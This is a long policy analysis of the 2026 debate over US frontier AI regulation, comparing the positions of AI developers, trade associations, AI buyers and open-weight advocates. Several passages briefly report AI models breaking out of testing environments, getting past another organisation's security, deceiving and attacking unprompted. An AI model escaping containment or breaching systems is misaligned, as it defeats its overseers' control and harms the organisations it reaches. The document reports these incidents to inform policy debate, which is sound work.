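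OpenAI became more willing to accept state rules over the summer. On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, Lehane called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and said that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acts. He also announced support for four California bills that had passed the legislature, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them but changed its mind after a jump in model capabilities. The bill on safety assessors would have California decide which organisations are qualified to assess AI risks. Lehane still preferred federal rules for that but no longer wanted to wait for them.

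Lehane also made a proposal in response to the kind of incident that worries Amodei. If a company's model gets past another organisation's security during development or testing and reaches its protected systems or data, the company would have to tell that organisation promptly in writing. This notice would be more useful to a hacked business than a report to a state office, and the requirement would be one of the few frontier rules to directly help ordinary Chamber members.

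He wanted the federal rules to apply only to the handful of well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems, and not to become a way of restricting open-weight models. He was less specific than Anthropic about blocking a release. He wrote that governments should agree on "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but did not say whether an official could enforce them against an unwilling company. He also said that OpenAI expected to support any legislation that materially raised the safety bar, so it could still accept giving officials that power.

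### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's essay of 12 September added a new demand to this debate, about how fast companies should make models more capable. The June framework was mainly about whether a company may release a model.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident, because he believed every frontier company should act as if the failure had been its own. He said he had not supported earlier calls for a pause because researchers would have gained little from extra time in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that matter now. Today's models can act as agents, deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults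 directly. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

The plan has three steps, and Amodei allows that companies and governments need not take them strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments and examines how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
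2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI made the same commitment. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The first step matters to the others because a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals have done so. But a company could host evaluators for years and still develop models as fast as before.

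Some people doubted the whole project for that reason. Anthropic had already suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI in June, but said it would work only if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had really slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Competitive pressure makes it unlikely that every company will slow, so a company gives up nothing by promising to slow only if the others do. But the condition is not unreasonable, because the same pressure would put a company that slowed alone at a disadvantage.

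Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a more basic objection about who decides. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse and wanted regulation to change the incentives. But he noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Amodei's plan does call for government regulation, so this criticism applies mostly to what the companies do before a law exists. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's highest safety standards are still badly inadequate, so he does not think that improving everyone's standards justifies leading the race. Amodei admits that a company has more influence when it is ahead but also speeds up the whole field.

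In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier generally. The last two go further than anything in the June framework, which treated automated research as a risk for developers to test for and report on. The November law would limit how far they could take it. Amodei still rejects a complete halt as both impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

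### How the other developers responded

OpenAI responded warmly, though Sam Altman seemed to have in mind something milder than limits on the rate of progress. He wrote that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work has significant costs. He mentioned monitoring and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. On this view, development slows because companies do more safety work, and it can speed up again if those costs fall. This doesn't require anyone to set a speed in advance, and neither does the similar position Lehane took three days before Amodei's essay, when he wrote that safety should come first if a company cannot meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities.

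Hassabis said that Amodei's direction was correct, although "the details need working through". He proposes a standards body that would develop ways of assessing frontier models and test them in areas relevant to national security. He would model it on organisations such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. He thinks the industry would probably have to fund it, because it would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Industry funding would help the body hire the best testers, who can earn far more at the companies they would be testing, but it would also make the body depend on those companies for money. Stockbrokers' dues fund the financial regulator too, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The strength of Hassabis's proposal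 would depend a lot on whether an AI standards body had a similar supervisor.

Musk publicly agreed with Amodei and said he had long been warning about AI. But he trusts officials less than Anthropic or OpenAI do. He told the Economist during the summer that someone in government without deep technical knowledge would find it hard to decide whether a model should be released. He said competitors could find problems in a week or two and would have an incentive "to keep the others honest". Competitors do have the expertise, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate problems in a rival's model, delay its release and learn how it works. Anthropic's framework would bar them from serving as official evaluators, because evaluators would have to certify that they were independent of AI developers.

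Microsoft took a middle position. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right, meaning to make models reliably act as people intend, and he liked the idea of embedded evaluators. But he did not want a handful of organisations to control the process, and asked for broad representation from other companies, countries and academic fields. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, supported the aim of developing advanced AI safely but thought that treating models like people, as he said Anthropic does with Claude, makes them riskier. None of the proposed laws would settle this disagreement about how to design models.

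Zuckerberg rejected coordination, writing that every laboratory has the "responsibility and incentive" to move at the pace it needs to train its models safely, and that companies already face significant liability if they cause harm. His position is much closer to the Chamber's than to Anthropic's, because he relies on existing law and the companies' own judgement. It contradicts the claim that competition prevents companies from slowing down alone. Amodei replied to arguments of this kind in November, writing that regulation should add to liability, not replace it. Liability works best when a company expects to be caught and can pay the damages. Both conditions might well hold for a data breach, but not for a disaster on the scale that Amodei describes.

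Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to the developers, went further than Zuckerberg, saying that market forces were enough and "we don't need any new laws". Nvidia earns more when its customers train more models, so a slowdown would directly affect its business.

The table compares the companies on four questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed policy papers, while the entries for the other four mostly reflect what their leaders said in 2026. "Not addressed" means that those statements do not answer the question.

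| Company | Who should test models? | Who could block a release? | What happens to state law? | Should development slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent evaluators, perhaps a government agency later | A government agency, possibly only through the courts | Federal law is mainly a floor, with narrow preemption at most | Yes, with legal limits on pace |
| OpenAI | The federal government, with a central role for CAISI, plus independent auditors | Not settled, though governments should set safety bars | States pass similar laws, which Congress then adopts | Yes, where safety requires it |
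| Google | A standards body, probably funded by the industry | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes, with the details still to work out |
| Microsoft | Embedded evaluators, under broad oversight | Not addressed | Not addressed | Open to it, if a few companies do not control it |
| Meta | Each company, with some outside audits | Each company | Not addressed | No coordinated slowdown |
| SpaceXAI | Competitors | Not addressed, but Musk doubts that officials could judge | Not addressed | Yes |

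### The White House accord

At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

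The accord fits Zuckerberg's position because each company agrees to checks without accepting a slower pace or a regulator. At the White House, he spoke about its several layers of auditing and said the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for much more, although Amodei noted in November that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Their argument implies that companies will weaken promises like these when keeping them becomes expensive, and the accord will be a fair test of that. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it does, Meta could be legally required to undergo the outside audits it has so far accepted voluntarily.

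## What technology trade associations argue, and how mixed membership shapes it

The technology trade associations whose members include large AI developers were more cautious about binding rules in 2026 than Anthropic or OpenAI. BSA accepted that Congress might regulate frontier models narrowly, and TechNet praised two federal proposals to do so but endorsed neither. CCIA prioritized preemption. NetChoice, which represents internet companies, favored the idea of a national law but not the audits that came with it.

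### What the associations asked for in 2026

BSA, the Business Software Alliance, represents companies that sell software to other businesses, such as Salesforce and Workday. On 10 July, BSA (2026) wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee that safety measures "may be appropriate" for frontier models that pose material risks to national security. It argued that a law should cover only models that exceed a high computing threshold and also show dangerous abilities in an evaluation. The law should concentrate on expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats and with advanced cyberattacks. If companies had to report incidents, BSA wanted a short list of reportable incidents and a single national body to receive the reports.

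Those conditions leave out much of what worries Dario Amodei. Read literally, BSA's wording covers a model that helps a person attack a computer system, but it does not clearly cover a model that attacks one unprompted. SB 53 covers both unprompted attacks and a model's escape from control. BSA may not have had such cases in mind. Thirteen days after BSA's letter, Representative Erin Houchin said that an advanced model had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

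Most of BSA's letter is about ordinary business AI. BSA wants each company's duties to match what it can know. A developer understands how it trained a model, an integrator understands the changes it made, and an adopter understands how the tool affects people. BSA also wants one national standard for developing and using AI, which would preempt the corresponding state rules.

CCIA wants preemption too, but it has been much less specific about what its members would accept in return. In January, it joined free-market groups such as Americans for Tax Reform in signing Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), which called for temporary preemption. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from tax revenue that he attributes to faster AI adoption. At the end of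 November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether CCIA would accept a federal floor and what the industry would trade for preemption.

CCIA does support some federal action. In March, CCIA (2026) backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill to promote AI standards and partnerships between the government and AI companies, which is work that requires very little of CCIA's members.

NetChoice praised the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, for setting a federal standard and for punishing people who misuse AI instead of "imposing unfair liability on platforms or developers". But its policy director, Patrick Hedger, wanted changes to the "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing requirements that he thought could expose trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI both want independent audits, so they had reason to like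 the auditing rules that NetChoice objected to.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has 80 member companies, from chip designers to frontier developers. In his 11 June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) asked Congress on ITI's behalf to write CAISI into law and increase its funding. BSA also described writing CAISI into law as a useful step.

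### What changed between the June draft and the July bill

The Great American AI Act draft covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, besides the frontier rules and a three-year preemption clause, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. TechNet president Linda Moore said the draft should advance a "long-overdue conversation" about clear national rules while avoiding "a patchwork of conflicting state regulation".

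Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the parts of the draft that concerned frontier models. The bill's duties grow with a company's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to continually assess whether its precautions are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it presents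 an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding.

The sponsors also narrowed preemption. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft because its preemption clause would have kept states from passing even light-touch rules on transparency and evaluation, according to a press release that Capitol Releases republished. The July version would stop states from adding duties for frontier developers on outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States would keep their general laws, child-safety laws and rules on how companies use AI, so Colorado's law would still bind the Denver bank.

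TechNet's second statement called for a federal framework for "evaluating national security risks", described the June draft as "a constructive starting point" and welcomed the new bill as a further step in the conversation. This time Moore didn't mention state laws. This may be because the July bill would have displaced a few frontier laws and left in place most of the state rules that TechNet's software members face. But two short press statements are weak evidence of a change of policy, and the bill's sponsors were still presenting it as a fix for the patchwork of state laws.

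Moore endorsed neither version. *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes policy institutes, advocacy groups and organisations that work on auditing AI, but no trade associations or frontier developers. Then on 19 November Trahan released a summary of a further revision that would turn the bill's preemption clause into a floor, so stricter state frontier laws would survive. That makes the bill much less attractive to an association that cares mainly about preemption.

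### How an association reaches a position

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why companies with a common interest often fail to lobby for it. Suppose a campaign costs $2 million and would save an industry $20 million. If the industry has a hundred equal firms, each gains $200,000 whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to let the others pay. If one firm would receive 15 per cent of the savings, or $3 million, it might pay for the whole campaign itself. Frontier developers are in the position of that large firm when a bill binds only them, while the landlords and lenders that would benefit from a looser law on automated decisions are mostly in the position of the hundred equal firms.

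Olson thought large associations survive by selling services that only members receive, with lobbying as a by-product. TechNet offers its members help with communications, a chance to meet policymakers, and an advocacy programme covering all 50 states. Axios (2024) reported that growing companies also want groups like TechNet to fight off bills they dislike. A company can value those services while disagreeing with some of the association's positions, so membership alone is weak evidence of its view on a particular AI bill.

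The association's staff usually write the first draft of a letter and save time by reusing language that members have already accepted. BSA's July letter refers the senators to its earlier papers on low-risk business AI and on dividing responsibilities among companies. The staff then circulate the draft to members, whose lobbyists object to some passages and ask for additions. In one passage of the July letter, BSA warns that language models will never be a complete cybersecurity solution without other layers of defence. BSA's members include Okta, Palo Alto Networks and Rubrik, which sell some of those layers. Outsiders can't tell who suggested the passage, but these companies had an obvious reason to welcome it.

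In a letter to congressional leaders, ITI (2025) described itself as "consensus-driven" and wrote that the letter reflected its members' collective opinions and "not the position of any one company". Consensus in an association usually means that no member objects strongly enough to stop the letter. Members seldom all agree with every sentence, and those that don't care about an issue often let it pass.

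When members do object, staff commonly either ask for a carve-out or avoid the subject. BSA, for example, asked for a threshold high enough to exclude less advanced models. Flynn testified a week after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, and he warned that regulating AI models would affect cloud companies and chip markets, but he took no position on preemption or on auditing developers. This is partly because the hearing was before the Banking Committee and much of his testimony dealt with export controls. Still, he discussed frontier models at some length without mentioning the most important bill about them.

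Political scientists have seen this in other industries. *American Business and Public Policy* (1963), a study of US trade policy by Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter, found that business groups with members on both sides of the tariff question often avoided taking a clear position. Philippe Schmitter and Wolfgang Streeck later added that an association has to satisfy officials as well as members, since officials stop consulting a group that always says no. That may be why TechNet and NetChoice greeted the June draft warmly and offered to keep working on it.

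Associations differ in how much control they give their funders. Chamber of Progress has stated in its filings that its corporate partners cannot vote on or veto its positions. That should make it easier for its staff to take sides when the partners disagree, although partners can still stop paying.

### A worked example

A hypothetical association has 40 members: 6 cloud providers, 10 chipmakers, 22 software vendors and 2 frontier developers. Congress is considering a bill that would bind only the two developers. It would require outside audits, let an official suspend a dangerous model, and preempt state laws on frontier AI. One of the developers wants the bill. The other accepts audits but thinks each company should decide when its own models are safe.

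The other 38 members have no new duties, but the rules could still affect them. A suspension would interrupt the cloud providers' business and might reduce orders for chips. Software vendors build products on the models, so they would like to see the audit reports and would hate to lose a model overnight. Some also worry that a later Congress will extend the rules to them. The staff can test possible sentences against these interests.

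| Possible sentence | Likely objectors | Can everyone sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Congress should pass this bill | The second developer, cloud providers, chipmakers | No |
| Congress should reject this bill | The first developer, some software vendors | No |
| An official should be able to suspend a dangerous model | The second developer, cloud providers, chipmakers | No |
| The law should cover only the most capable models | Nobody | Yes |
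| Congress should fund CAISI | Nobody | Yes |
| National rules should replace conflicting state rules | The first developer, if the national rules are weaker | Yes, if the wording stays vague |

The resulting letter praises the bill's aims, asks for a high threshold and one national standard, and supports CAISI. It closely resembles the real statements of 2026. A senator who read it would learn almost nothing about the suspension power, although one of the two companies the bill binds supports that power. Under consensus, a few strong objections are enough to keep that company's view out of the letter, so the 38 unaffected members don't need to outvote it. The same rule lets the company prevent the association from opposing the bill outright.

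### Members that disagree with their own associations

Several developers belong to more than one of these groups. BSA's July letter lists all its members, including OpenAI and Microsoft but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. Flynn named Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as ITI members and described an Anthropic cybersecurity programme as a member's work. TechNet has announced Anthropic and OpenAI as new members, at different times. Google and Meta have belonged to CCIA and NetChoice for years. BSA, the group most open to frontier rules, therefore includes OpenAI, which has asked for them, while the more sceptical CCIA and NetChoice have included Meta, which has not. This fits the idea that members shape positions, but BSA's members are mostly software vendors, and its letter could equally reflect their wish to keep such rules away from ordinary software.

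Members sometimes contradict their associations in public. ITI's 2025 letter opposed the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Two months later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the proposal and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff the same. Cloud providers buy large numbers of these chips, so they stood to gain from a rule that chipmakers disliked. ITI took a side on an issue that divided its members, which suggests that its consensus positions are far from unanimous.

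OpenAI's disagreement with BSA is milder. BSA wants Congress to preempt state rules, while OpenAI wants states to keep raising their standards until Congress acts. A company can hold both positions if it treats state laws as temporary. BSA also opposes routine reporting to regulators in most settings, while OpenAI wants serious incidents reported. However, BSA's letter leaves room for a narrow exception for frontier models.

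Other members don't add their own names to an association's endorsement. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* names supporters of the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let companies apply for temporary relief from federal rules while they test AI products. The list includes ITI, TechNet, NetChoice and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, as well as Meta and Microsoft in their own names, but not Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. ITI's support therefore can't be treated as theirs, though their absence doesn't show that they opposed the bill.

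A member company's strongest form of protest is to leave its association, but it then loses the association's services and contacts. Apple quit the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in 2009 over the Chamber's opposition to federal limits on greenhouse gases. Threats to a supplier, by contrast, can bring associations together. In March 2026, CCIA joined BSA, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association in a letter to the White House about the administration's dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Members that disagree about frontier rules can still agree that the government shouldn't punish a supplier in a contract dispute.

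Companies can also set up narrower groups for particular purposes. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* listed six members in 2025 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The forum requires proof that a member can build or deploy frontier models at scale. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others announced the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to build and share open tools for responsible AI. Microsoft belongs to both groups, as well as to BSA and ITI.

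## What companies that buy AI or build smaller models argue

Companies that buy AI want its developers to tell them more and to take responsibility for faults that customers cannot see, but they resist rules on how they use AI. Smaller developers, and developers that let anyone download their models, worry that safety rules will suit only the largest companies. Both groups dislike depending on a handful of suppliers, but they disagree about who should be responsible when a model causes harm.

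### What banks and hospitals want from suppliers

The Independent Community Bankers of America sent its *Response to Consultation* in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators. According to the response, small banks usually get AI when a company that already handles their accounts or fraud checks adds it to an existing product. The banks then take on the risks without having decided to adopt AI, chosen the model or seen its training data. The group therefore asked regulators to let small banks rely, within reason, on qualified vendors and on outside experts who check the vendors' work.

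The Denver bank can check whether its loan tool refuses some groups of applicants more often than others, but it cannot find out what the developer trained the model on or whether the last update changed how the model scores people.

In a letter, the American Bankers Association (2026) asked the Board to encourage developers to produce standardised, high-quality model cards. It also asked regulators to say what information a bank should be able to get from its AI provider. It added that regulators could press suppliers directly, using powers they already have under the Bank Service Company Act, a US law on companies that perform services for banks. The association also wanted suppliers to notify banks of AI features and let them opt out. Banks have trouble getting such terms themselves. The association wrote that when suppliers use AI in their own operations, many resist demands for monitoring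 and audit rights as too burdensome.

The bankers want documents about how AI models perform in ordinary use. Few banks could negotiate for these alone, but a rule could get them to every bank. SB 53 doesn't quite do this, because its summaries cover catastrophic risk and would be of almost no use to a loan officer checking whether a model treats applicants fairly.

They also have concerns about frontier models. The association wrote that cybersecurity had become more critical since Anthropic's Mythos arrived, and that banks may need to reconsider the 30 to 60 days they now typically take to install security fixes. However, it treated this as work for banks and their regulators, and warned that too much attention to extreme scenarios could draw money away from basic security.

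The Federation of American Hospitals (2026), which represents more than 1,000 tax-paying hospitals and health systems, told the US health department in February that developers of commercial AI must be accountable for harm caused by flaws in their products. Hospitals would remain responsible for the care they give. The federation wanted developers to explain the limits of their models and when a person needs to be involved. It also asked for trials at several sites before hospitals adopt a clinical tool, and for independent laboratories to produce results that buyers can compare. It did not want the law to treat hospitals as developers when they build tools for their own use.

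The Health IT End-Users Alliance (2026), a coalition of hospitals, physicians and health information professionals, argued that providers should not be liable for a tool's performance if they evaluated it in good faith and took steps to reduce any problems. It said that developers, who know how a tool works, are often best placed to prevent harm. It also asked for enforceable cybersecurity requirements on developers.

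That reasoning is persuasive for a fault hidden in the training data, but less so when a hospital uses a tool on children after the developer tested it only on adults, since the hospital chose the patients. Lawsuits and contracts usually settle such questions, but a federal law could change the answer. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the White House's March framework proposed that states should not penalise developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. The proposal concerns misconduct by others rather than defects, but the two can be hard to separate when a customer breaks the law because the developer explained a model badly. The hospital federation strongly supports a single federal framework that preempts state law, but such a framework might protect its members less than it protects their AI suppliers.

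### Why insurers opposed a rule for their own suppliers

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC, 2025), through which state insurance regulators coordinate their rules, published a draft in December 2025 that seemed to offer what the bankers wanted. The draft would require companies that sell data or models to insurers for purposes such as pricing and claims to register with state regulators. They would have to give regulators enough information about their data sources, model design, training data and assumptions to judge whether the results comply with insurance law.

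Insurers' associations objected to most of the draft in letters dated 6 February 2026. The American Council of Life Insurers (2026) wanted registration to be voluntary, partly because small insurers have little power to make a vendor register. AHIP, which represents health insurers, wanted the draft to exempt general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association predicted that the companies with the most advanced models would not register under rules for a single industry, so insurers would lose access to those models. It also worried that insurers could be held responsible for vendors whose operations they do not control.

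Buyers' fear of losing suppliers may be exaggerated, but it explains much of their position. A frontier developer that earns little from insurance can stop selling to insurers, but it cannot so easily leave the whole US market. Buyers therefore have more to gain from a duty that applies to a developer in every market, as a federal law on frontier models would, than from one that applies only when it sells to them. Insurers may also have a less public-spirited motive, because a regulator who can see inside a pricing model can more easily challenge the prices.

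Unlike the hospital groups, which tried to pass responsibility on, the life insurers agreed that insurers are ultimately responsible for obeying insurance law and must examine the models they buy. They argued, partly on this basis, that compulsory registration of vendors was unnecessary.

The American InsurTech Council, whose supporters include more than 120 startups that sell to insurers, agreed for a different reason. It wrote that the fixed costs of registration would drive out small vendors and leave the market to large ones. It suggested that regulators instead supervise how insurers manage their vendors, which would put the work on the startups' customers.

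The regulators continued, but more slowly. At their March meeting, they still planned to register vendors while keeping insurers accountable, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026). By July, NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) had limited the first phase to pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, such as home and car insurance.

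### Rules on the buyers themselves

The same industries are much less keen on AI rules that bind them. In August the bankers told House Democrats that Congress should preempt state AI laws in finance and avoid duplicating banks' existing risk management (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA urges federal regulation of AI, level playing field for financial services*, 2026). They said the real problem was that regulators supervise banks, but not other companies that offer financial services, for compliance with federal data-protection law. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) had similarly told the White House that existing federal rules could accommodate AI, though it wanted regulators to clarify what they expect when banks buy AI from others.

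Hospitals objected especially to letting patients opt out of AI. The federation pointed out that AI now checks for dangerous drug combinations as a doctor writes a prescription, and can quickly spot signs of a stroke on a scan. A hospital that let each patient refuse would need a second, manual process for the same work, which could be slower and less accurate. This argument is strong for safety tools built into hospital systems, but weaker for AI that drafts a letter or records a conversation, which a doctor could fairly easily do without.

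Insurers also asked regulators to make participation voluntary in a trial of a new tool for evaluating insurers' AI, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*.

Retailers want a uniform, risk-based federal framework for much the same reason as the Chamber. The National Retail Federation's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight* notes that even small retailers often operate in several jurisdictions. The federation has also defended its members' use of customer data and AI to set prices. Chain Drug Review's *NRF defends data-driven pricing and loyalty programs* reported that, ahead of a Senate subcommittee hearing on "surveillance pricing", the federation argued that data-driven pricing helps retailers offer discounts and stay competitive.

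Companies that buy AI can support new duties for developers and oppose them for themselves without contradiction if someone already supervises them. This argument is fairly reasonable for banks, because examiners inspect them regularly and frontier developers face no comparable inspections. It is weaker for retailers, because no such supervisor oversees their pricing.

Retailers have started to organise around AI testing. *NRF Joins PACT AI as Founding Member* announced that the National Retail Federation had helped found the Partnership for Assurance, Credibility, and Trust on AI, partly to give deployers "a voice in the policy" debate. The partnership also includes AI insurers and technical specialists, and it aims to build ways of independently assessing AI systems, according to MyChesCo's *SolasAI Joins Coalition to Set AI Assurance Standards*. Independent assessment may suit buyers better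 than government tests or a vendor's own assurances, provided that vendors agree to take part.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. A developer that instead serves a model online keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can watch for misuse, suspend accounts, add filters quickly or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this with a copy that someone has downloaded, and that person can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards.

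Safety rules therefore affect the two kinds of model differently. A duty to test before release applies to both, but a developer cannot monitor how strangers use a downloaded model and may never hear about an incident it would have to report. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act could stop new downloads from the developer but not retrieve copies already downloaded. A law that made a developer responsible for everything that happened after release might in practice prevent open release.

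Supporters of open models argue from these facts that the law should not demand control that a developer does not have. Critics argue that a developer that cannot withdraw a model should test it more carefully before releasing it, including with the safeguards removed. The critics' case is compelling for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but weak for a model with a low-risk use such as translating invoices.

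The AI Alliance (2025), a coalition of open-source developers and researchers that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, opposed New York's RAISE Act in June 2025, before the legislature voted. It called the bill a likely "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in the state. The group wrote that the bill would require developers to assess and reduce risks from an indefinite range of later uses, even though the companies that deploy an open model control how people use it. It predicted that providers of free models would forbid New York companies to use them, and that startups in the state would then have to pay for models they could otherwise use for free or make do with outdated ones.

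The letter was about an early version of the bill. The Alliance's objection to liability for other people's uses is weaker against the law New York later adopted, which is much closer to SB 53. But the Alliance also objected to written safety plans, calling the bill's safety protocol "layers of busy work" with no clear standard for what would be satisfactory.

The Alliance's other main complaint was that the computing threshold is a bad measure of danger, because smaller and more efficient models already compete with the largest ones. Covering small models that prove dangerous in tests would be the obvious remedy, but it would extend the law to more of the developers the Alliance represents. BSA's suggestion, to cover only models that exceed a high threshold and show evidence of dangerous abilities, would suit those developers better.

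### The July letter

In July 2026 the debate shifted to federal policy, as technology companies feared that the government might restrict open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter arguing that these models let companies match "the right model to the right job" without paying frontier prices, and keep them from depending on a single provider. The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of the weights once they release them, and that changes other people make are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need capable models as much as attackers do, and that outside researchers can find flaws in open models.

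The signatories also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which resembles the Chamber's approach. This is especially risky for open models, because thousands of people may have copies of a model by the time anyone demonstrates a serious harm.

The letter began with 25 signatories, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, and had 235 by early August, by Willison's (2026) count in *Open letters about AI development*. They include Cohere and the French developer Mistral, and AI customers such as DoorDash and Siemens. Michele Catasta, president of the coding startup Replit, which also signed, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent.

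OpenAI also signed, shortly after the first companies. It earns most of its money from models it serves online, so cheap open models compete with its products, but signing did not oblige it to release anything. Nvidia's interest is clearer, since every company that runs its own model needs chips.

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Dario Amodei replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but he warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He also disagreed with the signatories about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They called it a widely used technique and wanted legal action only against unlawful cases. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley’s defence of open AI models* that Amodei wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation and that another Anthropic executive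 called distillation "IP theft and industrial espionage".

Several investors also signed, including Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and General Catalyst. They often speak for startups in policy debates and have a financial interest in doing so, because they own shares in companies that could build on free models and would have to pay for compliance. Andreessen Horowitz has also invested in OpenAI and Mistral, so its interests are not only those of small companies. Its signature shows that it wants open models to stay legal, but doesn't show what tests it would accept for them.

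### Cohere's objection

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, responded within a day to Amodei's call for a slower pace. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but said the real dispute is over who writes them. He accused the dominant companies of using fear to win an exemption from competition rules so that they could set the standards and speed of development for everyone else, which he called a cartel.

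The word is harsh but not absurd, since companies that agree to slow down together are agreeing to limit their output. But the governments in Amodei's plan could reject a standard that mainly protects the companies proposing it.

One of Gomez's two historical examples was the US Securities and Exchange Commission's decision in 1975 to give official status to three credit-rating firms, whose income came from the companies they rated. By his account there were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI want could have similar problems. Anthropic's idea of paying evaluators from a common fund would address the conflict of interest, but regulators might still approve very few of them.

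Gomez's second example is closer to his complaint, because the rating firms did not write rules for their own competitors. In 1985 European carmakers won an exemption from competition law after arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

### What the two groups share, and where they part

Buyers and smaller developers both worry about depending on a few large suppliers. In June the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos, and Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, wrote that countries remain "dangerously dependent on a handful of big tech companies". Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument, because Cohere lets customers run its models on their own computers, where it cannot cut them off, as Nolan (2026) explained in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*.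 But the restriction would have worried any foreign bank that had built a service on Mythos, regardless of what Cohere argued. The life insurers similarly warned that a smaller pool of vendors would itself be a security risk.

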